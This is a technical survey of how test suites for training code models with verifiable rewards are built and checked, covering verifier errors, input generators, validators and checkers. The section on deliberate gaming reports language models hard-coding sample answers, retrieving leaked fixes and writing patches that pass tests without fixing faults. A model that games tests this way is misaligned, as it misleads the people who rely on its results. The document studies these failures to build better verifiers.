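*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the pass rate rises from 40% to 50%, while the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The average reward rises, but correct programs fall from 32% of all attempts to 30%.

In their model, two forces change the wrong share. First, wrong programs that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so the more of them there are, the harder the update pushes towards them. Second, learning to write correct programs can also change how often the model being trained writes wrong ones that pass. Learning to read the input properly, for example, might help brute force even more than it helps the efficient solution. This second force can also work in the other direction, and if it is strong enough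 to outweigh the first, the wrong share shrinks.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone. They compare two worlds with the same suite and the same model. Every program that passes is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The rewards are identical in both, so the updates and logs follow the same pattern. A monitor that uses only those logs must therefore raise false alarms in the first world as often as it raises true ones in the second, even if more of the same verdicts are logged.

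The proof assumes that every correct program passes and that the monitor has no other evidence of correctness. Reading some of the programs by hand, or submitting them to the real judge, provides other evidence. Moya and colleagues call these checks audits and show that auditing only some of the programs can be enough to get fewer false positives and more correct programs.

### When correct programs fail

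If the only correct program in a group of eight fails along with the rest, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. It is worse if the correct program fails and three wrong ones pass, because those three each get an advantage of +1.29 while the correct program gets −0.77.

CodeContests has more than 4,000 problems that almost no program can pass, and they show both effects. Their suites have a TPR of at most 0.1 and a TNR of at least 0.9, so J is between −0.1 and 0.1. A model that trains on such a problem gets either no signal or one that hardly favours correct programs, and the attempts still use computing time.

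Someone looking at the results could easily mistake such a problem for a hard one. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) found this confusion in software-repair tasks, where a model must fix a fault in an existing code repository. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among the tasks their model never solved than among those it often solved.

To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues selected training problems on which the TPR and TNR were both at least 0.9. That guarantees a J of at least 0.8 but gives less protection on hard problems. If both rates are exactly 0.9 and one in twenty of the model's attempts is correct, only 32% of the passing programs are correct.

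False negatives do less harm when the model can avoid them. In one test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark. The model stopped using the mark and eventually reached about the same score as with clean rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that when the checker rejected correct answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Something similar could happen with the topological sorting problem described earlier, in which an illegal test fails every program that uses one of two correct methods. The model can learn to use the other correct method.

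Partial rewards also make false negatives less severe. Wu and colleagues run several model-written programs on each test input and take the most common answer as the expected output. On 500 real problems, 5.27% of those answers were wrong. If a suite has 20 tests and such errors are independent, only about a third of suites will have no wrong answers, and a correct program will usually fail the rest under the all-or-nothing rule. With a fractional reward, a correct program loses about 5% of its score on average. Wu and colleagues add that all eight programs in a group are scored on the same suite, so an error that lowers every score equally cancels out when the software subtracts the mean, though they acknowledge that errors affecting only some of the programs do not cancel.

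### Deliberate gaming

Most false positives are passive, meaning that the program is an honest attempt and the tests happen to miss its mistake. The Qwen Team distinguishes these from reward hacking, where the model exploits a leak, for instance by finding the official fix online. The training software rewards both in the same way.

In their software-repair tasks, the model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. A contest program has fewer shortcuts, since it only reads an input and prints an output. It can store the sample answers from the problem statement, or print a constant that might be correct for some tests.

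Wu and colleagues looked for these tricks in 700 programs written by a model that had finished training, four for each of 175 recent contest problems. Sixty of the programs (8.6%) used one. Of these, 56 contained stored sample answers and 4 printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed the hidden tests. The other contained a correct algorithm and did not need its stored samples.

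Gaming therefore added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score. The inspection is weaker evidence about training, because it covered benchmark problems rather than the synthetic ones on which the model had earned its rewards. It also checked only for visible tricks, so a brute-force program that passed would not have counted as gaming. Wu and colleagues report that 566 of the 700 programs (81%) passed, although their best model scores 63.4% on the same benchmark. They do not explain the difference.

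*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined how often tests accept wrong answers designed to pass them. The audit used 49 software-repair tasks from the widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the fault, and Rajan checked whether each patch that passed behaved differently from the official fix.

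| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the official fix |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without sight of the official fix | 32.0% |

The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, but comparison with the official fix showed that on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the only successful "exploits" were the official fix itself. The current figures may still be too high, because a patch can behave differently from the official fix and still be valid. Counting only differences on cases that the task describes lowers the first two rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

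These rates are much higher than X-Coder's one passing program in 60, but the attackers had the advantage of seeing the tests, and some of their patches worked only for the exact file names or functions that the tests used. A model solving a contest problem sees only the samples, so it can hard-code little that would help on the hidden tests.

Rajan also examined programs that had already been used for training. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model, learned from runs whose patches had passed the tests. Of 873 such patches that differed from the official fix, reviewing models judged 6.9% to be wrong. One patch contained a special case for the exact path that the test checked. Others contained ordinary mistakes, such as loading only 400 of the 589 components needed.

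## Writing programs that generate test inputs

AlphaCode's mutations did not use the problem statement and could not turn a short input into a long one. A language model can read the statement, so dataset builders began asking models for new inputs. These inputs were small and often broke the constraints. Most builders now ask the model for a generator instead, a short program that writes a test input each time it runs.

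### From inputs to generators

Li, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *TACO*, asked GPT-4 to write the inputs directly. As with AlphaCode's mutated tests, they kept an input only if 30 correct programs agreed on the output. They aimed for at least 200 tests per problem because AlphaCode's audit had found few wrong answers once problems had about that many. The 1,000 problems reserved for evaluation average 202.3 tests, but the training problems average only 51.6.

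More tests would not have fixed the main weakness, which is that each test is small. A model has to write out an input piece by piece, and Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot do this for a graph with a million vertices. Even a tree with 200,000 nodes takes about 2.6 million characters if each line lists the two endpoints of an edge. For the inputs that a model still writes directly, He and colleagues set a cap of 300 characters, which is less than the 400 at which Codeforces cuts off the tests it displays.

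*rStar-Coder* (2025), which describes a very large dataset of contest problems, reports that models often hallucinate when asked to write input values directly, and that simple prompts tend to produce random inputs that are too easy.

A generator avoids both difficulties because the input size is just a number in the program, and the program can be written so that its output always satisfies the constraints. For example, the arrows in a topological sorting problem must not form a loop. A generator can put the points in a random order and draw every arrow from an earlier point to a later one, which prevents loops however many arrows there are.

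Random inputs almost never satisfy some constraints. He and colleagues give the example of a problem whose input is a list of up to 100,000 stick lengths that cannot form a polygon. Sticks fail to form a polygon exactly when the longest is at least as long as all the others together, so the generator can choose the longest stick first and then divide a smaller total among the rest. They show the model a correct solution to the problem, since such solutions often contain the necessary trick. They also forbid generators that keep drawing random inputs until one is legal, because these might never finish.

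Generators are still necessary with stronger models. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) lets a frontier model either write inputs directly or supply a C++ generator, and recommends the generator for maximum-size inputs.

### Why large random inputs are not enough

A large input can still be easy. He et al. illustrate this with a problem about a tree, a network in which every node except the root has one parent. Each edge has a length, and the program must add up the distances from every node to the root.

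An efficient program works downwards from the root. A node's distance is its parent's distance plus the length of one edge, so each node takes one addition. A slow program starts at each node in turn and walks up to the root, adding the edges one at a time. The number of steps it takes is

Steps = n × average depth,

where n is the number of nodes and a node's depth is the number of edges between it and the root.

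The simplest way to generate a tree at random is to add nodes one by one and hang each from a randomly chosen earlier node. This produces a random recursive tree, whose average depth is expected to be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n − 1 ≈ ln n − 0.42.

With the simple method, a tree of 200,000 nodes has an average depth of only 11.8. A chain, in which every node but the last has exactly one child, is the other extreme, with an average depth of about n/2 for n nodes. Choosing uniformly among all trees with labelled nodes gives deeper trees than the simple method.

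| Tree with 200,000 nodes | Average depth | Steps for the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| Random recursive tree | 11.8 | 2.4 million |
| Uniformly random labelled tree | about 560 | about 112 million |
| Chain | about 100,000 | about 20 billion |

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 million operations per second as a rule of thumb. At that speed, the slow program takes about a fortieth of a second on the random recursive tree, about one second on the uniformly random tree, and more than three minutes on the chain. Under a typical limit of a few seconds, it would pass both random tests but fail the chain. Running the generator again won't help, because a random recursive tree of this size has practically no chance of being a chain. A small chain won't help either, since the slow program takes only about half a million steps on a chain of 1,000 nodes.

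He et al. found the same thing with a real program. In an AtCoder problem, up to 100,000 squares of different heights stand in a row. A player starts on any square and can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A program written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B simulated the walk from every starting square. On random heights, a walk ends after about 1.7 comparisons on average, so a full row takes only about 172,000. If the heights fall steadily from left to right, every walk continues to the end of the row, and the total is about 5 billion. The program passed TACO's tests and the large random tests but timed out on a row with steadily falling heights.

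### HardTestGen's four input types

HardTestGen, the method He and colleagues developed, combines directly written inputs with three types of generator:

| Type | What the model writes | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMGen | The inputs themselves, modelled on the sample tests | 10 |
| RPGen | One function that returns a random legal input | 20 |
| SPGen, in place of RPGen when answers fall into categories | One function per category of answer | 10 per category |
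| HackGen | One function per way in which a flawed program might fail | 10 per scenario |

The LLMGen inputs are small and catch ordinary mistakes quickly. For RPGen, the model identifies each value's type and range and any constraints between values, then writes a function that generates random inputs. The table counts both kinds of input before filtering, so its figures are upper limits on what ends up in the suite.

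Random inputs to a yes-or-no problem often all have the same answer, so a program that always prints that answer would pass. In Backspace, for example, two long random strings will almost certainly give NO. To prevent this, SPGen has the model write one function for YES inputs and another for NO inputs, and each function runs ten times.

To make a YES input for Backspace, a generator can pick a random s, simulate a typist who sometimes presses backspace, and use the remaining text as t. NO inputs are also easy to make, but they can easily be too obvious. If t always contains a letter that s lacks, a program that only compares letters gets every NO input right.

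An example in the HardTestGen prompt avoids this. The problem gives two grids of zeros and ones and asks whether the first can be turned into the second by moves that each flip the four corners of a rectangle. For a YES input, the generator starts with a random grid and applies random moves. For a NO input, it does the same, then flips one more cell. Every legal move changes two cells in each row it touches, so no series of moves can undo a single flip, even though the two grids still look as though they might match.

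HackGen targets incorrect programs that would pass the other tests. The model first describes several flawed solutions, such as brute force or a standard algorithm that ignores a constraint. It then identifies situations where they would fail or run too slowly, and writes a function for each. He et al. instruct it to skip inputs that are merely large, since RPGen and SPGen already produce those.

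One of their examples is a problem in which the program repeatedly deletes pairs of equal neighbouring letters from a string of up to 100,000 letters. A slow program scans the whole string, deletes all the pairs it finds, and starts again. Three kinds of input have very different effects:

- A random string contains few pairs, so the program soon stops.
- A string such as "aabbcc" is full of pairs, but they all disappear in the first scan.
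- A string such as "abccba", whose second half mirrors the first, loses only the middle pair in each scan. At full length this takes about 50,000 scans and 2.5 billion steps.

Some HackGen inputs are small. In another problem, the task is to decide whether a whole number is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers YES for every even number is wrong only for 2, so the generator always returns 2.

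To see how much the generators add, He and colleagues judged the same programs with different parts of the suites. The figures show precision averaged over four difficulty levels.

| Inputs used | Programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Programs by GPT-4o | Programs by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMGen only | 42.4% | 80.9% | 62.7% |
| LLMGen and RPGen or SPGen | 64.7% | 91.2% | 76.8% |
| All types | 79.2% | 93.2% | 79.1% |

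Each row also has more tests than the one above it, so some of the improvement could come simply from having more tests. TACO's results suggest that this is not the main reason. Its suites are larger on average than the 30 inputs from LLMGen with RPGen or SPGen, but on the hardest problems they had a precision of 17.8% for the 7B model's programs, while those 30 inputs reached 47.7%.

HackGen added 14.5 points for the 7B model's programs but only 2.3 for people's. He et al. attribute such differences to slow programs. Of the wrong programs that models wrote, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those that people wrote. HackGen is therefore more useful for suites that train models than for suites that judge human contestants.

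A generator can contain errors. In one problem, the program must determine whether n can be turned into m by repeatedly multiplying by 2 or 3, with neither number above 500 million. He and colleagues told GPT-4o to stop before a multiplication would exceed the limit. The generator it wrote, which they print as an example, checks the limit only after multiplying and returns the result even if it is too large. A rough calculation suggests that nearly nine in ten of its inputs would be illegal. To catch such errors, builders also have a model write a validator that checks the generated inputs.

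### Cost and coverage

He et al. used GPT-4o to write all the inputs, generators, validators and special checkers. This cost an average of $0.23 per problem, or about $7,500 for the 32,500 problems they attempted.

Newer models write better generators, but the difference shows mainly on hard problems. When He and colleagues tried four models on 500 AtCoder problems, precision on the easiest problems was above 99% with every model. On the hardest, it was 76.8% with Qwen3-Coder, 84.2% with GPT-4o, 87.1% with Kimi-K2 and 93.2% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The method also matters. TACO's suites, whose inputs GPT-4 wrote directly, reached only 62.1% precision on the same hard problems.

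The current paper covers 26,600 problems, whereas an earlier version, *HardTests*, announced 47,000. The larger number matches the 47,136 problems that He and colleagues collected, many of which never received tests:

| Stage | Problems |
|---|---|
| Collected | 47,100 |
| Had a correct program and used standard input and output | 32,500 |
| Received a finished suite | 26,600 |

HardTestGen succeeded on 81.9% of the problems it attempted. On 6.6%, all the supposedly correct programs were wrong, and on another 5.9%, the filter that compares their outputs left no tests. Only 3.7% failed because the model and its generators produced no legal input. Most failures therefore involved the expected answers, not the inputs. Other papers, including *Klear-CodeTest*, still give the older total of 47,136 problems for HardTests.

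### Commands and seeds in CodeContests+

HardTestGen's functions take no arguments, so the size and shape of each input depend on choices inside the code. For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues instead had an agent write one adjustable generator per problem and a list of commands for running it. The agent works as follows:

1. It reads the problem statement and summarises the constraints on the input.
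2. It lists mistakes that contestants might make, along with unusual cases, and plans tests to expose them.
3. It writes a generator whose options control the size and type of the input.
4. It writes about 20 commands that cover small and large inputs and every special type.

A validator checks the results and reports any errors to the agent, which revises the generator and commands.

Wang and colleagues print a generator for a problem about a garden. The garden is a grid of at most 200 squares, each with up to 1,000 flowers, and up to seven of the squares are marked. The generator's options set the height, width, number of marked squares and type of garden. One type puts 1,000 flowers on every square, another packs the marked squares into a block, and a third places them in the corners first. A command for a full-sized garden of the third type could have these options:

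-n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type corners

The agent writes its generators with testlib, a C++ library that Codeforces developed for problem setters. The library handles random numbers and command-line options. Wang and colleagues simplified it to reduce compilation errors and calls to functions that don't exist. The random numbers have to come from testlib because the standard C++ facilities can give different results on different machines.

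A random generator starts from a seed, a number that determines all its random choices. Here the seed is a hash of the command, a number computed from the command's text. The agent may not change the seed, so the same command always produces the same test. To get another test of the same kind, a user adds a label to the end of the command. The generator ignores the label, but the label changes the hash and therefore the test. In *Solvita* (2026), a more recent system, generators also may not set their own seeds, and the system runs them repeatedly with seeds supplied from outside.

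This arrangement lets Wang and colleagues distribute a generator and a few lines of commands in place of large files. They also provide five sets of finished tests for the 11,690 problems, in which every command runs between one and five times:

| Release | Runs per command | Average tests per problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | 25 |
| 2x | 2 | 44 |
| 3x | 3 | 62 |
| 4x | 4 | 80 |
| 5x | 5 | 98 |

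Each additional run adds 18 or 19 tests, not 25, probably because some commands describe a fixed input that a new seed cannot change. The extra tests also bring diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues counted the problems whose suites accepted most correct programs and rejected most wrong ones. The 1x release had over 80% more such problems than the original CodeContests. The 5x release, with four times as many tests as the 1x release, had almost twice as many such problems as the original. Another run of the same command usually gives another test of the same shape, as with the random trees.

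### Different ways to direct the generator

Fu and colleagues tell the model which input shapes to try. Their prompt for tree problems lists chains, stars, complete binary trees, and binary trees with each node replaced by a chain of length √n. A model that follows the prompt will therefore test the slow path-summing program on a chain, even if it never identifies that program. For strings, the list includes palindromes and strings consisting almost entirely of the letter a. The model writes one generator for 80 regular inputs and another for 20 corner cases, and has up to three rounds to repair them.

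In Themis, Ye and colleagues have the model turn each problem's constraints into code before it writes any tests. The generator has separate functions for basic, corner and complex cases. With the best model they tried, Themis produced tests for 95% of problems. The full suites took too much compute to run during training, so Ye and colleagues cut them down, partly by keeping the tests that caught incorrect programs written by models.

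In *rStar-Coder*, GPT-4o writes a generator function with one or more size parameters, using CYaRon, a Python library for making contest data. The surrounding software then runs the function with every size from 1 to 9 and with powers of ten from 10 to 100,000. This gives 14 sizes for a problem with one size parameter and 196 combinations for a problem with two. The method reliably produces large inputs, but the example generator in the paper fills its list with random values. A generator like that would not catch the slow tree program at any size.

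*rStar-Coder* applies the method to 37,754 problems written by people and 380,560 that a model invented. Invented problems have no official tests to scrape or mutate, so all their inputs have to be new. Wu and colleagues, whose problems are also invented, used directly written inputs and CYaRon generators.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2025) tries every possible small input where the problem allows it. For Backspace, a single test could contain every pair of strings of up to six letters made from a and b. These 15,876 pairs have about 162,000 letters in total, which is within the limit of 200,000. This test would catch the program that only checks whether s ends with t, along with many mistakes nobody anticipated. It would not catch a slow program, so AutoCode also generates random inputs, extreme inputs and inputs designed to exceed the time limit. It then removes duplicates and selects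 a balanced mix of sizes, structures and difficulty levels.

Zhou and colleagues tested the contribution of each strategy on 720 recent Codeforces problems, using programs written by language models:

| Strategies used | Share of wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|
| All three | 1.3% |
| Without exhaustive small inputs | 1.7% |
| Without random and extreme inputs | 1.6% |
| Without inputs designed to exceed the time limit | 1.4% |

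Each figure has a margin of error of 0.2 points, so the last difference could easily be due to chance. This seems to conflict with HardTestGen's results, in which specially designed inputs helped a great deal with programs from a weak model. But AutoCode's strategies overlap, so removing one doesn't remove all of its effect. For example, the random and extreme category includes inputs built to defeat common greedy algorithms and to cause hash collisions, which can make a program very slow.

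The resulting datasets differ greatly in size:

| Dataset | Problems | Tests per problem | Source of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 26,433 | 51.6 in training | Written directly by a model |
| HardTests | 26,600 | 39 | Written directly and by generators |
| CodeContests+ | 11,690 | 25 to 98 | Generators with commands |
| Klear-CodeTest | 27,965 | 86 | Separate regular and corner-case generators |
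| rStar-Coder | 418,314 | Up to 14 with one size parameter | Generators run at set sizes |

The totals cannot be added together because the datasets share many problems. HardTests and Klear-CodeTest both draw on TACO and CodeContests, and TACO took nearly half its problems from CodeContests. For these shared problems, the newer datasets mostly add different tests.

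## Checking that inputs are legal and expected outputs are right

A generator can produce an illegal input, a supposedly correct solution can print a wrong answer, and a plain text comparison can fail a program whose answer is right. Dataset builders use validators to check the inputs, agreement among several solutions to check the expected outputs, and checkers to judge answers to problems with more than one right answer. Language models write most of the validators and checkers, so builders have to test those too.

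### Validators and their repair loops

For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues have a model read the problem statement, list every constraint on the input, and write a validator that tests them. The list covers number ranges, the layout of lines and spaces, and structural promises, such as a graph without loops. Two repair loops follow:

1. The software runs the validator on the sample inputs from the statement, which are certainly legal. If the validator rejects one, the model gets the sample and the validator's message and rewrites the validator. It also rewrites one that crashes or runs too long.
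2. The software runs the validator on every input from the generator. The error reports that guide the generator's repair name the broken constraint and, where possible, the line. The loop repeats until every input passes.

Tests written by human problem setters also need a second check. Wang and colleagues mention that Problem J of the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

The sample inputs are all legal, so they can expose a validator that is too strict but not one that accepts illegal inputs. Wang and colleagues say they have no automatic way to find a constraint the model overlooked.

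The validator they print as an example has this fault. It is for a map-colouring problem where one input may contain up to 35 maps, each with up to 35 countries drawn as polygons. The validator checks the number of countries, the coordinates and the order of the corners, but not the number of maps. An input with 1,000 maps would pass, and a correct program might then run out of time.

The same code also has an incomplete check for a constraint that the model did include. Countries may not overlap, so the validator checks whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another or whether their borders cross. Two countries with exactly the same border pass both checks, so the validator accepts the input.

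Zhou and colleagues test whether validators are too loose as well as too strict. For AutoCode, a model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. It then writes three validators, and the software keeps the one that classifies the most inputs correctly. An input with 36 maps would expose the missing count, if the model writes one. But the same model writes the inputs, their labels and the validators, so if it misreads a constraint, all three can be wrong in the same way.

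In their HardTestGen prompt, He and colleagues tell the model to check everything the statement guarantees, unless the check would take too long or make the code too complicated. One example is a problem about a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to n. For each position, the input gives the sum of all earlier numbers that are smaller than the number there, and the program must recover the ordering. The validator would have to solve the problem itself to find out whether a list of sums is possible, so the prompt limits it to checking n and the length of the list.

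A generator can easily guarantee the rest by choosing a random ordering and computing the sums from it. But HardTestGen also uses small inputs that the model writes directly. These have no such guarantee, so an impossible list of sums could get through.

CodeHacker, Shi and colleagues' system for breaking wrong programs, starts with a calibration phase in which a model attacks its own validator. In each round, the model writes an illegal input that the validator might accept and a legal but unusual one that it might reject, such as a list with a single item. If either attack works, the model is shown the inputs that the validator misjudged and rewrites it. The loop ends after a set number of consecutive rounds without a successful attack.

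Shi and colleagues print two CodeContests+ validators that they corrected:

- In a problem about memory blocks, each block has size 2^b, with b between 0 and 29. The validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1.
- In a problem about a social network of up to 2,000 people, the statement allows at most 100,000 friendships. The validator allowed one for every pair of people, almost 2 million in total. A correct program designed for 100,000 could time out.

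Some validators are too hard for the model to write. For example, a problem statement may guarantee that a graph has a route visiting every point exactly once, which is known to be hard to check. Checkers can be similarly hard to write when they must compare two graphs or do very precise geometry. Human experts wrote or repaired these programs by hand, which they did in under 5% of cases, mostly for problems with a Codeforces difficulty rating above 2000.

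With the corrected validators, Shi and colleagues measured the share of legal inputs in four datasets:

| Dataset | How the builders checked the inputs | Legal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Agreement among 30 solutions | 71.4% |
| TACO | Agreement among 30 solutions | 81.8% |
| HardTests | Validator, with illegal inputs discarded | 97.3% |
| CodeContests+ | Validator, with repair of the generator | 99.7% |

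The improvement cannot be attributed to validators alone, because the two newer datasets also get most of their inputs from generators. The constraints that HardTestGen skips may explain part of the remaining 2.7% in HardTests.

Xie and colleagues go further in VeriContest. Experts approve a formal list of the input constraints, and a verification tool called Verus must then prove that the generator always satisfies them. This rules out coding mistakes in the generator, but the proof doesn't cover constraints missing from the list. Xie and colleagues consider that a small risk, because people can easily review input constraints by hand.

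### Agreement among reference solutions

Datasets sometimes label incorrect programs as correct, so He and colleagues rank the sources of their reference solutions. Programs that AtCoder accepted and solutions from CodeContests come first. Solutions from user-written guides on Luogu, a large Chinese judge site, come second, along with TACO programs that pass TACO's own tests. TACO's other programs come last.

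HardTestGen takes up to eight human-written programs for each problem, preferring the more reliable sources, and runs them on every input. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, those outputs become the expected ones. AlphaCode's rule is stricter, since a single faulty program among 30 could eliminate a good test. But eight programs form 28 pairs, and if the two programs in any pair share a bug, their wrong outputs could become the expected ones.

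Fu and colleagues rely on agreement between solutions even to check the inputs. Their Klear-CodeTest has no validator and keeps an input if two reference solutions give the same output within the problem's time and memory limits. Otherwise the error goes back to the model, which revises the generator. They point out that correct solutions can give different outputs for some inputs that pass a format check. But solutions can also give the same meaningless output for an illegal input, as in the topological sorting example with a loop, so agreement can't replace a validator.

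Agreement would be strong evidence if programs made mistakes independently. Say each of two programs is wrong on a given input with probability e, and two wrong programs print the same output with probability c. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is then

e²c / ((1 − e)² + e²c).

If e is 5% and the answer is YES or NO, two wrong answers always match, so c is 1 and the chance that both programs give the same wrong answer is about 0.3%. For a long numerical answer, c and the risk are both tiny. But if both programs make the same mistakes, the risk goes back up to 5%.

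Different programmers do make the same mistakes. For example, two C++ programs might add up a list in a signed 32-bit variable, which cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647. Given three values of one billion, both will typically print −1,294,967,296. If the judge's own tests have only small totals, both programs are labeled "correct". A rebuilt suite with larger numbers will then store the negative total as the expected answer, and every program that adds correctly will fail.

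Discarding the inputs on which programs disagree can also remove useful tests. Two programs can disagree on three of 40 inputs and still satisfy the 90% rule. If one of them mishandles a rare case, those three inputs may be the only ones that reveal the mistake, and without them the test suite would miss the same mistake in a model's program.

Agreement is also misleading when a problem has several valid answers. Two correct programs may print different answers, so the filter discards a good test. They may also print the same answer because they use the same method, and the suite then treats that answer as the only right one. HardTestGen reduces this risk by using its checkers to decide whether two outputs are equivalent.

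### Problems without a trusted solution

Invented problems have no human solutions. *Confidence-Gated Transductive Test Generation for Code Reranking* (2026) notes that reliable expected outputs are often harder to obtain than inputs. It describes two common approaches: taking the most frequent output of many candidate programs, or having a stronger model reason about a particular input.

Expected outputs can also come from a slow program that searches exhaustively for the answer. Such a program is easier to get right than an efficient one. *ALGO* (2023) has a model write one and uses it to compute the expected outputs for small inputs. The resulting tests agreed with the real judge more often than the sample tests did, by 37.39% on CodeContests problems and 5.72% on LeetCode problems.

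He et al. tried a version of this for problems without reference solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a brute-force program, a validator and ten generators for small, tricky inputs. It also wrote one maximum-size input with no expected output. A program passed that test if it finished in time, even if its output was wrong.

One example is a card game with two rows of letters and blanks. The player wins if the rows can be made identical by rearranging each row and replacing every blank with one of seven letters. The model couldn't solve the problem efficiently, but its brute-force program tried every replacement and got every test answer right. This approach is practical only when there are few blanks, because k blanks can be filled in 7^k ways. Ten blanks give about 282 million possibilities, and a legal row can have 200,000 cards.

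On 165 AtCoder problems, 17.7% of wrong programs passed these suites of 11 tests, compared with 32.5% for AceCoder, an earlier method in which a model writes both the inputs and the outputs. Both methods rejected under 3% of correct programs.

When Zhou and colleagues' AutoCode generates a problem, the model writes an efficient solution and a brute-force one to check it, and the system accepts the problem only if their outputs match on all the tests. Of the problems that passed, 94% were correct. Both programs can still be wrong in the same way if the model misinterprets its own problem. An efficient solution can also match on small inputs but overflow on large ones.

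*rStar-Coder* uses a method called mutual verification, which needs no program that anyone trusts beforehand:

1. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, writes 16 solutions to an invented problem.
2. The software runs them all on at least 50 inputs of different sizes.
3. If at least 60% of the solutions print identical outputs on the whole set, the software accepts both the outputs and the solutions that produced them. Otherwise it discards the problem.

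This works if correct programs all give the same answers and wrong ones usually fail in different ways. For problems modelled on Codeforces problems rated above 1600, only 40% of the solutions have to agree, so that more hard problems are kept. That means seven of the 16 solutions are enough, so two groups of seven with different answers could both qualify.

About 24% of the 1.57 million invented problems survived the filter. It removes many unsolvable problems, which is part of its purpose. But because it requires identical outputs, it probably also removes many sound problems that have several valid answers.

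rStar-Coder tested the accuracy of majority voting on 64 human-written problems with known solutions, using 3,150 inputs. The majority output was right for 96.8% of the inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs together, only 12.7% of its outputs were right. The test took a separate vote on each input, so the stricter rule, which requires agreement on the whole set of inputs, may be more accurate. But accuracy could be lower on invented problems, because their statements may be less clear than those of human-written ones.

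The effect of the remaining 3.2% depends on how the errors are spread. If they were independent, a suite of 50 tests would have a 20% chance of containing no wrong output. If they cluster, nearly all of them could come from two of the 64 problems having every output wrong. Clustering seems more likely, because one model wrote all 16 solutions, and they can share the same misreading of a problem statement. Wu and colleagues, who also label outputs by vote, found that accuracy improved as they went from 4 solutions to 16, but more solutions from the same model do little to correct a shared misreading.

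### Why some problems need a checker

In topological sorting, a suite that stores one valid order and compares each program's output with it as text will fail correct programs that print a different order. Storing every valid order is impractical, because 20 points with no arrows between them have about 2.4 quintillion.

A checker tests the properties of the answer instead. For topological sorting, it does the following:

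1. Confirm that the program's list contains every point exactly once.
2. Record each point's place in the list.
3. Confirm that every arrow starts at an earlier place than it ends.

This needs no stored answer and takes only a few steps per point and arrow.

He and colleagues found that 25.4% of their problems need a checker, which they call a custom judging function. Some of these problems have only one answer but many ways to write it. In one AtCoder problem, the program divides one number by another, and the answer may be off by up to 0.001. A program by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B printed the quotient to ten decimal places. It passed the official tests but failed TACO's, which compare text.

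*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark of model-written tests, excludes every problem that needs a checker, so its results don't cover a sizeable part of competitive programming.

### How models write and test checkers

In HardTestGen, the model reads the statement and a correct program and decides whether comparing outputs as text is enough. If not, it writes a function that receives the input, the tested program's output and the reference output. For some problems, the function only sorts two lists before comparing them. For others, it uses the reference output to determine whether a solution exists, then checks the tested program's solution against the statement.

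Wang and colleagues give the model ready-made checkers for common formats, such as whole numbers, decimals with a set tolerance, and YES or NO in any capitalization. The model writes a new checker only when a problem has several valid answers.

They print a checker for the garden problem described earlier, in which a program must choose a connected group of squares that includes all the marked ones and destroys as few flowers as possible. The checker adds up the flowers on the chosen squares and compares the sum with the reference total. It then confirms that the group includes every marked square and that the marked squares are connected. If the program's total is lower than the reference total, the checker reports an internal failure, since the reference is supposed to be the minimum.

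This alarm can expose a wrong reference solution, but the printed code raises it before checking the marked squares. A program that chooses no squares destroys no flowers, so it triggers the alarm. The program still isn't accepted, but the error message points to the reference answer as the problem.

The agents in *Solvita* write checkers that are not allowed to read a reference answer. If the answer is unique, the checker computes it by brute force. Otherwise, it tests for the required properties. A wrong reference solution therefore doesn't affect the checker's verdict, but confirming that an answer is optimal can be as hard as solving the problem.

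A checker that is too loose creates false positives that no extra input can remove. Suppose a topological sorting checker skips step 1 and rejects an output only if some arrow starts at a later place than it ends. If the code gives missing points the place 0, a program that prints nothing would pass every test and earn the full reward, because 0 is not later than 0.

Shi and colleagues found a milder case in CodeContests+. The task is to split a phone number into groups of two or three digits with hyphens between them. The checker deleted all spaces from the output and then split the text in a way that ignored a hyphen at the end, so it would accept "12-34-" for the number 1234. The corrected version checks every character.

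Even experts can miss such gaps. Xie and colleagues wrote formal output conditions for a LeetCode problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Their first version accepted the positions −9 and −8. They found the mistake by altering correct outputs and checking whether the conditions accepted the altered versions. They consider output conditions, which have to describe the whole relation between question and answer, much harder to review by eye than input constraints.

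Builders test checkers much as they test validators. Wang and colleagues run each checker on the sample output, but this again catches only checkers that are too strict. Zhou and colleagues have a model write 40 test cases, each with an input, a plausible output, the reference output and the correct verdict. They then keep the best of three checkers.

In CodeHacker's calibration phase, the model tries to get a wrong output accepted or an unusual correct one rejected. Because the model could be mistaken about which outputs are correct, Shi and colleagues restrict these attacks to tiny inputs, require the model to work out the answer step by step, and have a second model review the result.

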